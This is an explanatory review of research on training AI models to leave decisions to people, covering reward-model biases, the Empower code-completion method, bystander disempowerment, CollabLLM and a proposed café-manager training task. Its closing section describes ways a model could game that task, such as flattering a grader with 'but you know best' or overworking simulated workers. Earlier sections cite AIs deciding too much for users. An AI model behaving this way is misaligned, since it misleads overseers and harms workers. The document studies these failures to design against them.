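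Newer reward models' preferences about length are harder to predict. In *PIKA* (2025), the preferred answer was the longest of five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the bias towards wordy answers and overcorrected.

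Length is also a poor guide to how much an instruction leaves open, so biases other than a preference for length may matter more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Preference models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs but the version laid out as a list in 89.5%, so a numbered procedure might score well partly because of its format. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were about 23% less accurate, on average, when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. An instruction such as "Change the number if you see a reason" might score lower for the same reason, although nobody has tested this.

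Users' ratings have a related weakness. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations in which the AI risked deciding too much for them. They did so much less often in the few conversations where they had acted on the AI's words and often said they regretted it. The paper also tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over. Picking the answer the model scored highest, out of as many as 32, hardly changed how often the AI took over.

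This evidence shows that preference training doesn't reliably teach restraint, but not that it always makes models more controlling. None of these studies compared giving workers tight instructions with giving them loose ones.

Simply penalising detail could teach a model to be vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can push a model towards others.

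### Empowerment and the Empower method

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, the closest thing to a working method, for an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Empower trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop before the programmer has a real decision to make. It doesn't need ratings from people.

The method is based on empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In mathematical terms, it is the mutual information between an action A and a later situation S:

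> I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, measured in bits. H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the later situation but didn't see the action. Suppose a café worker is equally likely to decide on 20, 30, 40 or 50 sandwiches. H(A) is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the choice. If the worker can carry out any of these choices, the number of sandwiches on the counter at noon reveals the decision, so H(A | S) is zero and the worker's empowerment is two bits. If the AI has ordered bread for only 20, there are 20 sandwiches on the counter whatever the worker decided, so H(A | S) is still two bits and the worker's empowerment is zero.

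The original 2005 definition of empowerment uses the largest influence a person could have. Ellis and colleagues instead use "effective empowerment", which depends on what the person is likely to do. A worker who may make any number of items but always makes 40 therefore scores zero. Skill also affects the score. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) used the same measure to assess how capable AI agents are and found that agents that did better on tasks scored higher. A low score could therefore mean that a worker has few choices or doesn't know how to use them.

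Empower doesn't calculate this quantity directly. Mutual information can't be larger than the entropy H(A), so if the next thing a programmer would type is easy to predict, typing it gives them little empowerment, and the assistant can write it for them.

To prepare the training data, Ellis and colleagues took solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each one at a random point. Given only the code up to the cut, a language model estimated how likely each following piece was. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole continuation. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation with a probability above 2^−η and then stop. The researchers choose the value of η (eta).

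Suppose a programmer is adding up the café's weekly sales and has typed "for day in". The probabilities below are made up.

| Next piece of code | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far |
|---|---|---|
| `week` | 94% | 94% |
| `:` | 99% | 93% |
| (new line) | 98% | 91% |
| `total` | 35% | 32% |
| `+=` | 80% | 26% |
| `sales` | 20% | 5% |

With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 80%, so the assistant stops after the new line and the programmer decides what to do with each day. With η = 4, the threshold is about 6%, so the assistant also writes `total +=` and leaves the programmer to decide what to add up.

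Some unpredictable choices are unimportant. Empower would stop at a variable's name, for example, even though a programmer could pick any of a hundred names without changing what the program does.

### How well Empower worked

Ellis and colleagues asked 18 people to solve a programming problem, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower with η = 4. The other was the same language model without this training, limited to about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more.

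| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They still ignored more than nine in ten and, with fewer suggestions to choose from, accepted fewer in total (about 17 each, compared with 21). They may have liked Empower because it interrupted less, rather than because it stopped at the right places. Testing this would have required a third assistant that made equally short and rare suggestions but stopped at random.

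The researchers did include assistants with short or random stopping points in a larger test, where language models played the programmer. The table shows the share of 554 problems solved.

| Assistant | Gemma as the programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as the programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
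| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every pairing, though by very different margins. The paper's summary reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the detailed results, only the Llama 3.1 8B assistant came close, with gains of up to 191%, while the two Qwen assistants gained at most 107%. The model simulating the programmer also wrote the solutions used for training, so each assistant had learned to predict the same model it later helped. People are less predictable, and all the problems came from programming competitions.

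### From completing code to directing people

Empower leaves a choice open when it is hard to predict, whether or not the person should be the one to make it. A café worker's break is easy to predict if they take it at two o'clock every day, but that is no reason for the AI to start assigning it. A new worker's guess about which fillings contain nuts may be very hard to predict, but the AI should not leave them to guess.

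Empower could also produce vague instructions. The model that estimates probabilities is given only the text so far, so it can't predict that 12 guests have booked for lunch. An AI manager trained this way might write "Make lunch for" and stop, even though it has the booking and the worker doesn't. To avoid this, the training would have to distinguish facts that the AI should pass on from choices that the worker should make.

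A directive also differs from a code suggestion. A code assistant does the predictable work itself, and a programmer can ignore its suggestion by typing something else. An AI manager tells somebody else to do the work and may cut their shifts if they ignore the instruction. When code stops halfway through a line, the programmer can see what is missing, but a worker may not notice that an instruction has left something open.

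### When helping one person takes choices from another

An AI that gives one person more influence may leave others with less. To study this, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The user and bystander each tried to reach goals, and boxes could block their way. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

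| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Maximising empowerment did less harm than helping with the user's goal, especially when the assistant was powerful. But it still reduced the bystander's influence in more than a quarter of the grids. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't have helped the user.

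The same problem could arise in a café. If the AI lets the morning worker choose any shifts, the afternoon worker may get only what is left. Yang and colleagues tried adding the user's and bystander's empowerment together, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the first method had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

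A simple sum also doesn't reflect how influence is divided. The total is ten whether two workers have nine units and one unit or five each. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that gives less credit for unequal power. For instance, adding the square roots gives 4 for the unequal split and about 4.5 for the equal one. Someone would still have to decide who to include in the calculation, since customers and the owner have interests in what the café's workers may do.

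### Rewards for what happens later

Another approach is to delay the reward until the effects of an answer are visible. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations. After the model writes a reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward depends on how well the user's task turns out and how engaging the conversation is, with a penalty for length.

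In one example, a simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote a full program that also changed capitals to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't wanted. A language model judging only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated this above a reply that asked questions first. The reward for the whole conversation was higher for the reply with questions, which led to a correct program.

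Across three kinds of task, the trained model did 18.5% better than the best alternative. In a study of 201 people writing documents, it increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases and 28% of clear ones, while the original model did so in 16% and 10%. The wider gap between its two rates shows that the trained model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked many needless questions, which would annoy a worker with customers waiting.

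Rewards based on results can also help an AI decide which single point to specify. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes a game in which people manage a virtual kitchen. Players assign the chopping, cooking and plating of four burgers to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds. An algorithm used records of earlier players to estimate how much following each possible if-then rule would improve the final result. It then gave new players the best rule as a tip and left all other decisions to them.

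In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip for the rest of the game was "Server should cook twice". By the last round, 19% of the players who got this tip had found the best possible strategy, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got no tip or a different one. Experienced players had also recommended having the server cook, but only once, which was too few times. A simpler algorithm, which looked for actions common in good play, produced a tip about plating that made people do worse.

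In the easier version, the experienced players' advice, "Strategically leave some workers idle", was correct but didn't say which workers or when. It helped less than the algorithm's tip, "Chef should never plate". An AI meant to leave people room for judgment may therefore do better to be specific about one important action than to give vague advice about everything. Players who got the algorithm's tips also found improvements that the tips didn't mention.

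The method has limits for an AI manager. The researchers could calculate the best way to play, and players had no local information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers also gave players a new tip when the chef left, whereas a café worker may have to rely on an instruction written before the problem arose. The advice to have the server cook twice probably seemed wrong to players, so they followed it less often than the advice from experienced players. This is a reason for an AI to explain a surprising instruction.

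Training can also aim to improve the person's skill. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded 142 people choosing exercises for imaginary clients with randomly varied help from an AI. The kinds of help included an explanation without a recommendation and advice only on request. They used these records to train one system to choose the help that would make people most accurate and another to choose the help that would teach them most.

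In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the first system consistently improved accuracy. The second taught people more than the first only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that learning gave a weaker signal than accuracy, and that none of the available kinds of help taught people reliably. An AI manager would face the same difficulty, because it can see the café's takings every evening but a worker's improvement may take months to show.

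### Written guidance from developers

Developers also write documents describing how they want a model to behave. *Who's in Charge?* explains that training now often includes artificial examples generated from these documents, alongside people's ratings.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also distinguishes reliance that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance they wouldn't. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may push back on a request that seems to go against the user's long-term goals, but should respect the user's final decision. When acting as an agent, it should also keep to a scope of action agreed with the user.

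Both documents deal mainly with people who give the model instructions, rather than people who take instructions from it, such as a barista with an AI manager. The constitution asks Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't working for, but leaves open how much say they should have over their own work. A developer could add guidance for this case, such as "When you direct people, let them decide when to take their breaks, and tell them which other choices are theirs."

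Written guidance can reserve a choice for a person even when the AI would choose better, which a reward for good results can't do. But it suits choices that somebody can list in advance, while whether to leave the number of sandwiches open depends on the worker, the forecast and what might go wrong.

### A training task in which conditions change

For such cases, developers could combine the delayed reward of *CollabLLM* with a disruption like the chef's departure, as in the following task, which nobody has tested.

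1. The model receives a brief about the café, including the forecast, the bookings, the owner's aims and the worker's experience.
2. It writes one directive and can't send another until lunch is over.
3. On some mornings, conditions then change in a way that only the worker can see. The bread doesn't arrive, or a coach does.
4. A simulated worker, or sometimes a real one, acts on the directive.
5. The model's reward depends on how lunch went by the owner's standards, minus a charge for the worker's time and effort.

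The frequency of surprises affects what the model learns. Suppose 40 sandwiches is exactly right on an ordinary morning and 70 is right when a coach arrives. A fixed order for 40 loses nothing on an ordinary morning and 30² = 900 on a coach morning. An experienced worker who chooses freely loses 52 on average every morning, as in the earlier example. If the coach comes one morning in ten, the fixed order loses 90 on average, more than the worker does, so the model learns to leave the number open. If the coach comes one morning in 20, the fixed order loses only 45, so the model learns to fix the number. Developers who add too many surprises would teach the model to leave too much open.

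A better directive may be "Make 40, but change the number if you see a reason." Suppose the coach comes one morning in 20. If the worker makes 40 on ordinary mornings and uses their own judgement when the coach arrives, the average loss is 52/20, or about 3. The model may discover instructions like this, which combine a number with room for judgement, because the task rewards the result and doesn't require the instruction to be either tight or loose.

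With this reward, the model would learn to leave a choice open only when doing so improves lunch. To protect choices that belong to the worker, such as when to take a break, the developers would have to list them and give no reward for any instruction that makes one of those choices for the worker, even if lunch goes well.

A model could game this task by learning which surprises the developers use and writing a separate rule for each. "If a coach comes, make 70; if the bread fails, make soup" would score well in training but fail when the oven breaks. The developers could reserve some kinds of surprise for testing. The penalty for taking up the worker's time would also discourage long lists of rules.

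The model might also succeed with vague directives if the simulated worker is too similar to it. Two copies of the same language model could make the same guess about what "the usual" means, while a person would have no idea. Using different models as workers would help, but the developers would still need to test some of the directives on people who know only what the directives contain.

If a grader reads the directives, the model could learn to add a phrase that raises its score. *Who's in Charge?* reports that its grader sometimes judged the same advice differently because one version added words such as "but you know best". The simulation should carry out any penalties the model sets, and the simulated worker should remember them the next morning, so that such words don't earn a reward when the worker has no real choice.

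A model could also get good results by working people too hard. A simulated worker doesn't get sore wrists or quit, so a directive to "do whatever it takes" might earn a high reward every day. The penalty for effort is meant to prevent this, but if the developers set it too low, the model will learn to use the worker's freedom to get unpaid work.
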